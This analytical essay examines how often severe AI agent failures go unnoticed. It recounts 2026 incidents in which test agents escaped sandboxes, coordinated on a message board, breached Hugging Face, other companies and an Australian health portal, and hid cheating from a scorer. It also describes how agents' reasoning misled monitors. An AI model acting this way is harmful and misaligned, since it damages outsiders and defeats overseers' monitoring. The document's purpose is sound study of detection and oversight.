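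Attackers may not use these methods much, and current models resist many of them. In rebuilt versions of twelve published attacks of this kind, the five main models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. But people don't notice copied data the way they notice deleted data, so real disclosures may also be less likely to reach a catalogue. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Investigators would have to search systems for signs of copying, whether or not anyone had complained, and count the cases.

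The four collections record different parts of what a test would need:

| Collection | Cases | Severity | Silence period | Discovery channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22 | Not rated | Yes | Yes |
| Bajaj | 36 public | Four levels | Estimated hours to detection | Only in part |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Whether anyone suffered harm | No | Only how the event became public |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 244 | Type of harm, not its size | No | No |

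Combining the collections wouldn't fill the gaps, because each has its own rule for which incidents to include, and such rules can by themselves create a correlation between severity and visibility.

### When a severity scale measures visibility

Some collections grade severity but make visibility part of the grade. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, scores 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for deception and for exceeding what the agent was allowed to do. It sorts them into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. This grading is useful to a company deciding how closely to watch its agents. Using it to test whether severe failures are harder to see would be circular, because an agent that is harder to catch gets a higher grade even if it does no damage.

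In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) audited 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group runs for climate and ocean research. In one, an agent found the correct data on the area of each grid cell but didn't use it. In another, a system subtracted one kind of historical climate record from a model's forecast and reported the difference as climate change, although part of it was the model's own bias. A reviewer caught this error. Kuznetsov and colleagues rank mistakes with grid data as the most severe for unsupervised agents "precisely because they are invisible in the output".

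They also give a better reason for concern, which is that an agent can repeat the same mistake across a thousand analyses with no colleague watching. The harm depends on how many people use the results and for what, so one flawed flood forecast does more harm than a thousand flawed practice plots.

METR relies mostly on public reports and says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. The same limitation applies to every collection here. The deletions show that some severe failures are highly visible, and Bajaj's cases show that others raise no alarm, but we can't tell from either group which kind is more common among severe failures.

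A single operator could collect better evidence. Wu already records how long each failure lasted and who found it, but would also need to write up the crashes, have someone grade potential harm without knowing either of those facts, and check a random sample of the assistant's work for unnoticed failures.

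## How the 2026 breaches by laboratories' own agents came to light

Between July and September 2026, it emerged that agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Incident catalogues rarely record how long a failure went unnoticed, but these companies log what their agents do and have published many of the dates. For each breach, we can therefore ask when the harm began, who noticed it and when, and how long the company then took to tell the victim and the public.

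### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, an exercise that measures how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. In its August technical report, OpenAI describes how they got out and broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators counted 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

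The realised severity was lower than this suggests. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with exercises like the one they were taking. But the agents could change some of the company's source code, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a summary by an IT firm. Nothing they changed reached the software that Hugging Face publishes. The potential severity was much greater, because the harm could have spread to that software's users if it had.

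Accounts of the attack give different dates, mostly because they count different events:

- **July 8:** The agents reached the internet.
- **July 9:** They broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running. Hugging Face's timeline starts here, at 02:28 UTC, because it recovered the agents' logs from this application.
- **July 11:** At 04:38 UTC, they first extracted data from Hugging Face's own production systems.
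- **July 13:** The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 UTC.

The campaign lasted more than five days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for just under two and a half days. The attack first harmed Hugging Face on July 11.

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze, the agents' last action came after the security team had cut network access, so staff must have recognised the intrusion by July 13. The company's monitoring used language models to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

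Hugging Face's staff could have noticed the attack sooner. noze reports that several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them and their priority was set too low. The attack was busiest on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

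Noticing the attack was also not enough to establish what it had done. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that a fuller analysis later recovered. A company that stopped at the simple search could have closed the incident while most of them still worked.

OpenAI took longer to recognise its part in the attack. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff investigated, found credentials belonging to Hugging Face, and contacted the company again on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face and a week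 after the attack ended.

OpenAI says that the activity behind the July 19 alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company therefore discovered the harm to Hugging Face only after its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. The alert was prompt, coming at 12:03 UTC, but it did not prevent harm because the agents worked faster than the people investigating. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, and staff began to stop the evaluation at 17:37.

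### Signals that OpenAI misjudged

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
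- **July 5:** Heavy agent activity had made an internal software store unavailable the night before. Staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline.

OpenAI did pause the evaluations after the second alert. It removed the credentials the agents had used, blocked the weakness they had exploited and reported that weakness to the software's developer. It resumed the evaluations on July 7, and a day later the agents reached the internet again by another route.

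The July 5 failure was easy to notice because a service went down and an alarm sounded. Staff repaired the software, but the people in charge of the response did not understand that the agents had been communicating or what this meant. According to OpenAI's report, they were unaware of the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. That information did not reach the people who decided whether to resume.

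These decisions are easy to judge too harshly. Agents in ExploitGym have to attack software, so scanning a network might look like part of the task. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff investigated and correctly dismissed in those months, so we can't tell how unusual the June 27 alert looked at the time. The July 5 findings were much harder to dismiss, because the agents had no permission to take over a shared service.

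OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If it had kept the evaluations switched off after July 5, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened that month, since the agents that carried it out were working on evaluations that had resumed. People saw the signals in the agents' behaviour but did not recognise how much harm they foreshadowed, and more alarms would have done little to change that.

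The agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

### Three breaches in Anthropic's logs

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which the agent had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, each involving a different organisation:

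| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to enter more of its infrastructure |
| A research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

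Anthropic regards the first incident as the most serious. In all three incidents, it had told the agent that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic identified all three by July 24, so the earliest went unidentified for between 12 and 16 weeks. It told the victims on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Later in its public post, Anthropic writes that "the affected organizations" had not detected the activity, but it was still trying to contact the third, so it could hardly have known this for certain.

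One part of the second incident, the agent's upload of its package to a public registry, was detected at the time. The registry automatically removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage but did not lead anyone to Anthropic. The registry's software presumably handled the package like any other malicious upload, and it could not identify the author as an agent taking a test.

The agents had also left unusually clear evidence. In each of the four Opus runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. The Mythos model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then concluded that it was not on the real internet. Only the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. These remarks sat in Anthropic's records for up to 16 weeks, and the company acknowledges that it and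 its testing partner could have read them more thoroughly.

The breaches went unnoticed for months because nobody had searched for them. Once somebody looked, finding them took about a day, so the long delay is little evidence that they were hard to detect. A routine search in May might have cut the delay for the April cases to a few weeks with the same detection methods.

### The Medicare portal

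On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on health gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got past repeated blocks to reach both public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government says the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but investigators have yet to confirm this.

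OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in mid-August, while reviewing earlier tests and training after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he wants the investigation to find out why the government's systems did not detect it.

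Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on Guardian reports, traces what happened to the email. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on September 11. The agency, Services Australia, informed the national cyber security authorities on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. A minister later explained that the inbox also received hoaxes. An email from a stranger claiming that an AI had broken into a government website could easily look like one, so somebody had to recognise that the notice was real.

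### Late recognition and late disclosure

The table below counts the silence period up to the moment when anyone, whether victim or operator, recognised the breach.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Code run on 41 servers; credentials, internal data and private code taken | Credentials taken; access to production data; malicious package run on 15 systems | Non-public files accessed; no evidence of access to patient records |
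| First harmful act | July 11 | April (earliest) | June 18 |
| First signal | Alerts at OpenAI from June 27; alerts at Hugging Face during the attack | The agents' written reasoning, unread at the time | None reported before OpenAI's review |
| Recognition | Hugging Face by July 13; OpenAI on July 20 | Anthropic by July 24 | OpenAI in mid-August |
| Notice to victims | July 20, when the victim already knew of the attack | July 27 | September 10 |
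| Publication | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | July 30 | September 24 |
| Discovery channel | The victim's monitoring | An audit by the operator | An audit by the operator |
| Silence period | Under 2.5 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | About 8 weeks |
| Operator's delay in telling victims | Same day | 3 days | About 4 weeks |

For about the first eight weeks of the 84 days between the Medicare breach and the email, OpenAI failed to notice what its agent had done. For the remaining four, it knew but failed to tell the victim. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

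Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, and a duty to notify victims promptly could have shortened the second. Even with an email on the day of discovery, the Australian government would have been unaware for eight weeks. But the second period was easier to shorten, since that required only a message, and it may have prolonged the risk, because Services Australia could hardly fix a weakness it didn't know about.

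On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach was not among them, according to Tom's Hardware. For security reasons, the framework puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track, and the six reports came from faster tracks. It is reasonable not to publicise a weakness before the victim has fixed it, but the delay means that cases that harm outsiders can be missing from a company's published record for longer than cases that don't.

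In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI took a long time to recognise the attack, but it told the victim on the day it recognised its involvement and the public a day later. Anthropic also acted quickly once it had looked. Judging these companies only by the time from harm to publication would confuse slow detection with slow disclosure.

### Did size make the difference?

The pattern seems to favour the sceptics. The victim of the largest attack noticed it within days, while the smaller breaches went undiscovered for weeks or months. An earlier incident at Hugging Face also fits this pattern. On May 26, OpenAI agents working on an unrelated task used other people's exposed credentials to create files and a small application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Neither company has reported that Hugging Face noticed it at the time, and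 the harm seems to have been slight.

But the July attack was large mainly in its volume of activity. Hundreds of agents took part, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, so it had many chances to detect the attack. A single agent copying the same four repositories might have done much the same damage while leaving far fewer signs. The case is therefore good evidence that attacks involving a lot of activity are hard to miss, but weaker evidence that harmful ones are.

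The breaches are also harder to rank by harm than by size. Four runs of Claude Opus gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's production data. If that company was one of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached, nobody there had noticed. Anthropic doesn't say what the rows contained. If they held customers' bank details, those customers might reasonably regard that breach as worse than the loss of five datasets of test material.

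The victims differed too. Hugging Face is a technology company whose monitoring picked out an attack from thousands of routine events. We don't know how closely the companies in Anthropic's cases watched their systems, and the Australian government has admitted that its own monitoring missed the breach. There were five breaches, and only one victim is known to have noticed, so we can't separate the effect of an attack's size on detection from the effect of the victim's defences.

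All four of the less visible breaches came to light because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed it. It is encouraging that a visible disaster can lead people to hidden failures with a similar cause. But these four might have stayed hidden much longer if the July attack had never happened, or had happened to a company with weaker monitoring.

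Anthropic's search covered only cybersecurity tests, in which it expects agents to attack systems. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching health spending, and OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their restrictions in May during tasks involving a spreadsheet and a missing protein file. A review limited to cybersecurity tests would have missed all of these incidents.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many other cases there are. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. In a letter of September 2, he complained that the company's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks but had not told Australia. The outside investigators could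 not settle the number either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that OpenAI had defined the incident as running from July 7 to 13, which excludes both the May activity and the June breach. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

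A large breach that nobody has noticed would be missing from the table, and such a breach would be the strongest evidence against the sceptics.

These cases also provide little evidence about whether users catch severe failures, because the agents were mostly taking automated tests. When an agent announced that it had reached a real company's database, there was no ordinary user to read the message and object. An agent working for a customer would usually have a person involved, although the recorded sessions showed that such people miss a lot.

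The agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases also ran without some of the safeguards the companies put on their products. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its agents did. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies, and OpenAI tested its reviewer on an attack it already knew about. An attack that looks less like hacking might be harder to flag.

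The laboratories could reconstruct these breaches because they had kept records of the runs, including the agents' reasoning. A business that deploys an agent to answer emails or update accounts may keep far fewer records, and may have nobody with the time to read them. If its agent entered somebody else's system in April, the business might find no record of it when it searched in July.

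## What a clean deployment record can prove

When a company finds no serious failure in its agent's records, how much it has learned depends on whether the records would have shown one. AI developers face the same problem when they cite months of uneventful use as evidence that a model is safe.

### Uneventful use as evidence

Some developers publish risk reports that work like safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published soon after the model's launch in February 2026, considers whether the model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Part of the argument relies on the record of Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors, which people had used widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. If any of these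 models had been consistently pursuing a harmful goal, Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs, and it had seen none. Because it had trained Opus 4.6 in a similar way, it thought the new model was also very unlikely to have such a goal.

This argument works best for behaviour that would appear in many situations. Suppose a model with a harmful goal acted on it in one session in 10,000. A million sessions would contain about 100 such acts. Even if people had only a 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To keep its record clean, the model would have to hold back almost everywhere or hide its acts almost perfectly for months. Anthropic accepts that this is possible in principle, but considers a model at or below the current frontier very unlikely to arrive at such a strategy without intermediate failures that revealed the danger.

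A clean record should lower our estimate of the risk, but how much depends on how likely an incident was to become known. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is prone to serious misconduct. If such a model had a 90% chance of causing a known incident within six months, six clean months would lower our estimate to about 1%. If that chance were only 12%, they would lower it to about 9%.

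Developers and reviewers have given this evidence different weights. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from after the model's release because it wanted an analysis that would also apply to later models. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A month later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeated the argument about earlier models but gave it less weight, since the new model was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases.

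At the time of all three 2026 assessments, Anthropic already had records of a serious incident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' real systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had tried eight times to abandon its task. Anthropic missed the transcripts in its July review and found the breach only in August, while gathering material for METR. In its September account, Anthropic counts this as the fourth incident, after the three it disclosed in July.

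The argument in the Opus 4.6 report concerns goals that a model pursues across many situations. The January breach doesn't refute it, because Anthropic found no sign that Claude was doing anything other than the exercise it had been given. But there were no known breaches in February partly because nobody had searched the transcripts.

Developers can also overlook a whole area of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that was still open when Anthropic published a broader risk report in February. In that report, Anthropic had not considered the platforms where contractors chat with its models as a source of risk. The gap lasted eleven months, according to the technology blog rud.is (2026). Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that real harm resulted, but it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time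 from "very low" to "low" and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk by the same step in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimate changed when Anthropic discovered the incidents, up to seven months after the first of them happened, so the earlier, lower rating partly reflected how little it had looked for them.

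### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to turn a clean record into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose an agent fails in each run with probability p, independently of every other run. The chance of no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

We want the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, this is the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, so we set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

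n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After a million runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million runs. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

The derivation assumes that somebody records every failure. If each failure has only a probability d of entering the record, a run adds a failure to the record with probability pd. Replacing p with pd gives

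p ≈ 3/(nd)

| Detection probability (d) | Upper bound after a million clean sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per million |
| 0.12 | 25 per million |
| 0.01 | 300 per million |

The middle value, 0.12, comes from the WildChat conversations, where 12% of chat failures drew a visible reaction. Those failures were of every severity and involved old chatbots, so 0.12 is only a placeholder for the probability of detecting a severe agent failure. The actual probability could be much higher or lower.

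If the probability of detecting a failure is 0.01, an agent can fail many times and still have a clean record. If it failed 200 times in the million sessions, we would expect to detect only two of those failures, and there would be a 13% chance of detecting none.

We can't learn the detection probability, d, from the record. Collecting more sessions lowers the limit, but an operator with d = 0.01 needs 100 million clean sessions to justify the claim that an operator with perfect detection can make after one million.

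Short records prove very little, even with good detection. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated observer that reads the output of Wu's assistant each morning and looks for errors that the assistant has turned into plausible text. The observer reported nothing in its first 12 days of full operation. Wu had committed in advance to describing a quiet period as absence of evidence, and so did not claim that the observer was accurate. Even if the observer would have caught every failure, 12 clean days are consistent with failures on up to 22% of days, treating each day as one run. (The approximation 3/n gives 25%, which is slightly too high because n is small.)

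### What 141,006 runs showed

Anthropic's July review shows that a count of zero can be misleading. Before the review, nobody had linked a breach to any of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Taken at face value, that record would have given an upper bound on the breach rate of 3/141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000. Anthropic then found six affected runs, or 4.3 per 100,000, which is twice that bound. METR has agreed to investigate independently, so the count could still change.

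The estimated rate is 4.3 per 100,000, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 8.4. If the true rate were 8.4, we would expect about 11.8 affected runs and would see six or fewer only 5% of the time. Both figures depend on the review having recognised every breach in the runs it covered.

The rule of three failed here because its users would have assumed a detection probability of 1, when the true probability before the review was close to zero. A detection probability of 0.12 would have given a bound of about 18 per 100,000, well above the rate Anthropic found.

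The runs were also not independent. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. Because the exercise also had an open internet connection, every attempt was another chance to attack the same real company. Counting those four runs as separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how much we know.

Repetition weakens a clean record in the same way. Anthropic hasn't said how many different exercises the 141,006 runs covered. Suppose there were 1,000, each run about 141 times, and every run of an exercise ended the same way. The record would contain 1,000 independent observations, and a count of zero would give an upper bound of 300 per 100,000 exercises. Real repetitions vary more, so the effective number of observations would be between 1,000 and 141,006. Even the exercises weren't fully independent, because one outside partner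 had built all those that led to breaches.

The January breach can't be added as a seventh run, because it came from transcripts that the first search had missed. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven affected runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, but this isn't a useful failure rate either, since many of those agents presumably had no opportunity to attack anything real.

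These rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic had told the agents to break into a system and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents have. The affected runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than a typical customer session. An assistant that books meetings would probably do much less damage of this kind, but it could do other kinds that a cybersecurity test wouldn't reveal.

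### Estimating what the record missed

To use the corrected rule, an operator needs evidence about d from outside the record. There are at least four ways to get it.

The most direct way to check a clean deployment record for missed failures is to audit a random sample of the sessions in which nobody reported a problem. If one in 10,000 of these sessions contains a severe failure, an operator needs to audit about 30,000 (3 × 10,000, by the rule of three) for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At ten minutes a session, this would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. If the auditors recognise only half of the failures they read, the operator needs about 60,000 sessions for the same chance of finding one.

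Such an audit can be worth the effort. If the auditors find no failures in 30,000 sessions and would have recognised any that occurred, the upper bound on the failure rate is 100 per million. A million sessions without a complaint give an upper bound of 3 per million if users notice every severe failure, but 300 per million if they notice only 1%. In the second case, the operator learns more from auditing 3% of the million sessions than from the absence of complaints across all of them.

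Auditors who do find failures can use them to estimate d. Suppose users flagged 50 severe failures in a million sessions and the auditors find 3 unflagged ones in their 30,000. This suggests about 100 unflagged failures across the million sessions, so users caught 50 out of 150, or a third. Three is a small number, though, so the detection probability could plausibly be from about 15% to 70%.

An operator can audit fewer sessions by concentrating on risky ones. If all severe failures occur in the 5% of sessions where an agent can delete data or contact outside systems, the rate in that group is one in 500, and auditing 1,500 of those sessions is enough. But the operator has to guess correctly which sessions are risky. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was only looking up health spending, a task an operator might not have classified as risky.

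Auditors must also be able to recognise a failure from the logs. A security hole may look like ordinary code until somebody attacks it. Because reading thousands of sessions is slow, operators increasingly use AI models as auditors, and agents can mislead these models. Anthropic tested part of its offline monitoring on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the agent had not mentioned it.

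A second approach is to plant known faults and count how many the monitoring catches. If an operator stages 50 failures and its monitoring catches 40, that suggests a detection probability of 0.8. Unlike an audit, this doesn't require waiting for rare failures to happen.

But people can plant only faults they have thought of. Wu tested the observer's fixed rules on ten faulty outputs. The rules caught all six that resembled past incidents and none of the four with new patterns, such as an invented conference acceptance. An operator would therefore estimate the detection probability as 1 after planting only the first kind and 0 after planting only the second. Wu also labelled 24 past incidents and found that 16 had left no trace in the text the observer reads, so planting faults in that text could not have tested for them.

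Anthropic's checks on its newer defences have a similar limitation. Anthropic reports that monitors meant to stop agents from escaping their test environments reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built those monitors after the incidents.

Planted faults can also contaminate the record they are supposed to check. For about two months, Wu's test software wrote made-up failures into the assistant's real history several times a day. And operators can't ethically injure a stranger as a test, so they can learn little from planted faults about whether outsiders would notice harm or know whom to tell.

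The third approach compares the failures found by two different methods. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many animals in a second catch are marked. An operator can estimate the total number of failures in the same way, for example by checking how many of the failures found by human reviewers were also flagged by an automated monitor covering the same sessions.

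Suppose the monitor finds 40 failures and the reviewers find 30, with 12 in common. The reviewers caught 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all failures, their 30 finds imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the two have found 58 different failures, so an estimated 42 remain hidden.

This works only if the reviewers are equally likely to catch a failure whether or not the monitor catches it. In practice, both are more likely to catch obvious failures than subtle ones. If there were another 100 failures that neither could detect, their counts would be the same, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200. The estimate is therefore usually too low, and it may be much too low for severe failures that are also subtle.

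Anthropic's two searches can't rule out further incidents, even though the formula suggests that none remain. The first search found three incidents and the second found those three plus one more, which gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. Both searches relied on AI to go through transcripts, so a breach that left little trace in them could easily have escaped both. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents when it ran the second search. With so few incidents, even a search that finds all four known cases may have a true detection rate as low as 47%.

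Finally, an operator can wait, because many failures are discovered eventually, which makes older sessions better evidence than recent ones. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 sessions a month for ten months, and a certain kind of failure always takes six months to discover. Only failures from the first four months would have been discovered by now. If there are none, n is 400,000 instead of 1,000,000, and the bound is 7.5 per million instead of 3.

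Operators can't easily know how long to wait for failures to surface. Wu's failures came to light within 60 days, but Anthropic's January breach took about seven months. Operators can measure a delay only once the failure is discovered, and a six-month record can't include a delay of a year, so their estimates will tend to be too short. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, but they can estimate the number from decades of past claims. An operator may have used its agent for less than a year.

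Waiting for a longer record does not help with failures that never surface. Also, by the time a record is old enough to trust, the developer has often replaced the model.

### New models, new tasks and rare disasters

A million clean sessions with one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but they count as only one observation of the process that produced it. If a developer has released ten models and none had a serious flaw, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next model will have such a flaw is about 26%. More sessions with each model don't lower that bound. A developer can reasonably claim more if the new model closely resembles the last, which is why the Opus 4.6 report relies on that model's similarity to Opus 4.5. The report also warns that developers can't use this kind of argument to claim in advance that all their future models will be safe.

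Models from the same developer can differ greatly. Anthropic simulated the conditions of the breaches, with an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. The rates would be lower in ordinary use, but experience with the two Opus models would have been a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves.

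Part of the difference may come from a small choice in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. It now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

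New tasks have the same effect as new models. If only 2,000 of an agent's million clean sessions involved making payments, the bound for payments is 3 in 2,000, or 1,500 per million. Clean records can make this worse, because they encourage people to give agents more authority. An operator who lets an agent send its drafts after a year of faultless drafting has little evidence about how it will handle sending.

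The rarest disasters are the hardest to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered aircraft software that should fail no more than once in a billion hours. One copy of the program would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours. They also showed that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if we know nothing else about it. A good record with earlier programs from the same developers adds some confidence, but too little to support a requirement this strict.

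Popular AI agents accumulate experience much faster than aircraft do, because thousands of copies can work at once. They could reach a billion clean sessions, which with perfect detection would give an upper bound of 3 failures per billion sessions. That would be excellent for most kinds of failure. But an agent at that limit would still average three failures in its next billion sessions, which is a lot if each one brings down a hospital network. A bound close to this would also require a high probability of detecting this particular kind of failure on tasks like those the agent will do next.

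When failures are scarce, researchers can measure how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each of a set of test queries, the probability that a model would respond in a specified harmful way. That probability can be so small that the harmful response might never appear in an ordinary test. They then measured how the highest probabilities rose as they added queries, and used the trend to forecast the highest probabilities among many more queries. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries.

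This gives more information per test than counting failures. Anthropic used a related method on the research model that stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off only about 5% of the time. An ordinary record would show one agent that stopped and omit the more important fact that it would usually have continued.

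These forecasts still work only if someone has specified the harmful behaviour and can recognise it. The test queries also have to resemble the ones people will send. A forecast based on customer-service questions is little help in predicting how an agent with access to a payment system will behave, and it can't cover a type of failure that nobody thought to test for.

### Loud, silent and externalised failures

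A clean record is most useful for obvious failures that hurt the operator's own users. If users report 90% of deleted databases to the operator, a million clean sessions support an upper bound of 3.3 deletions per million sessions, for that model and that mix of tasks. Outsiders can conclude less, because they see only what the operator publishes. If the operator would disclose one in ten of the deletions reported to it, a clean public record over the same sessions supports a weaker upper bound of 33 per million.

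For silent failures, the number of sessions somebody checked matters more than the number that took place. An operator who audits 30,000 random sessions, finds nothing and would have recognised half of any failures can claim a failure rate below 200 per million. Millions more sessions without complaints lower that figure only if users could have noticed the failures. The audit also has to include whatever the agent changed, because Wu's observer could read every word the assistant sent and still could not see most of its past incidents.

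When only outsiders are harmed, the user and the operator may both have clean records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that causes such harm may hold the main records of it and have no reason to read them unless something outside prompts it to. If an injured stranger's experience cannot reach the record, d is zero and no number of clean sessions gives any bound.

Operators can learn whether their agents have harmed outside systems by asking the owners. Suppose a company asked the owners of 300 systems, picked at random from all the outside systems its agents had changed. If every owner investigated properly and found nothing wrong, the company could estimate that the rate of harmful changes was below about 1%.
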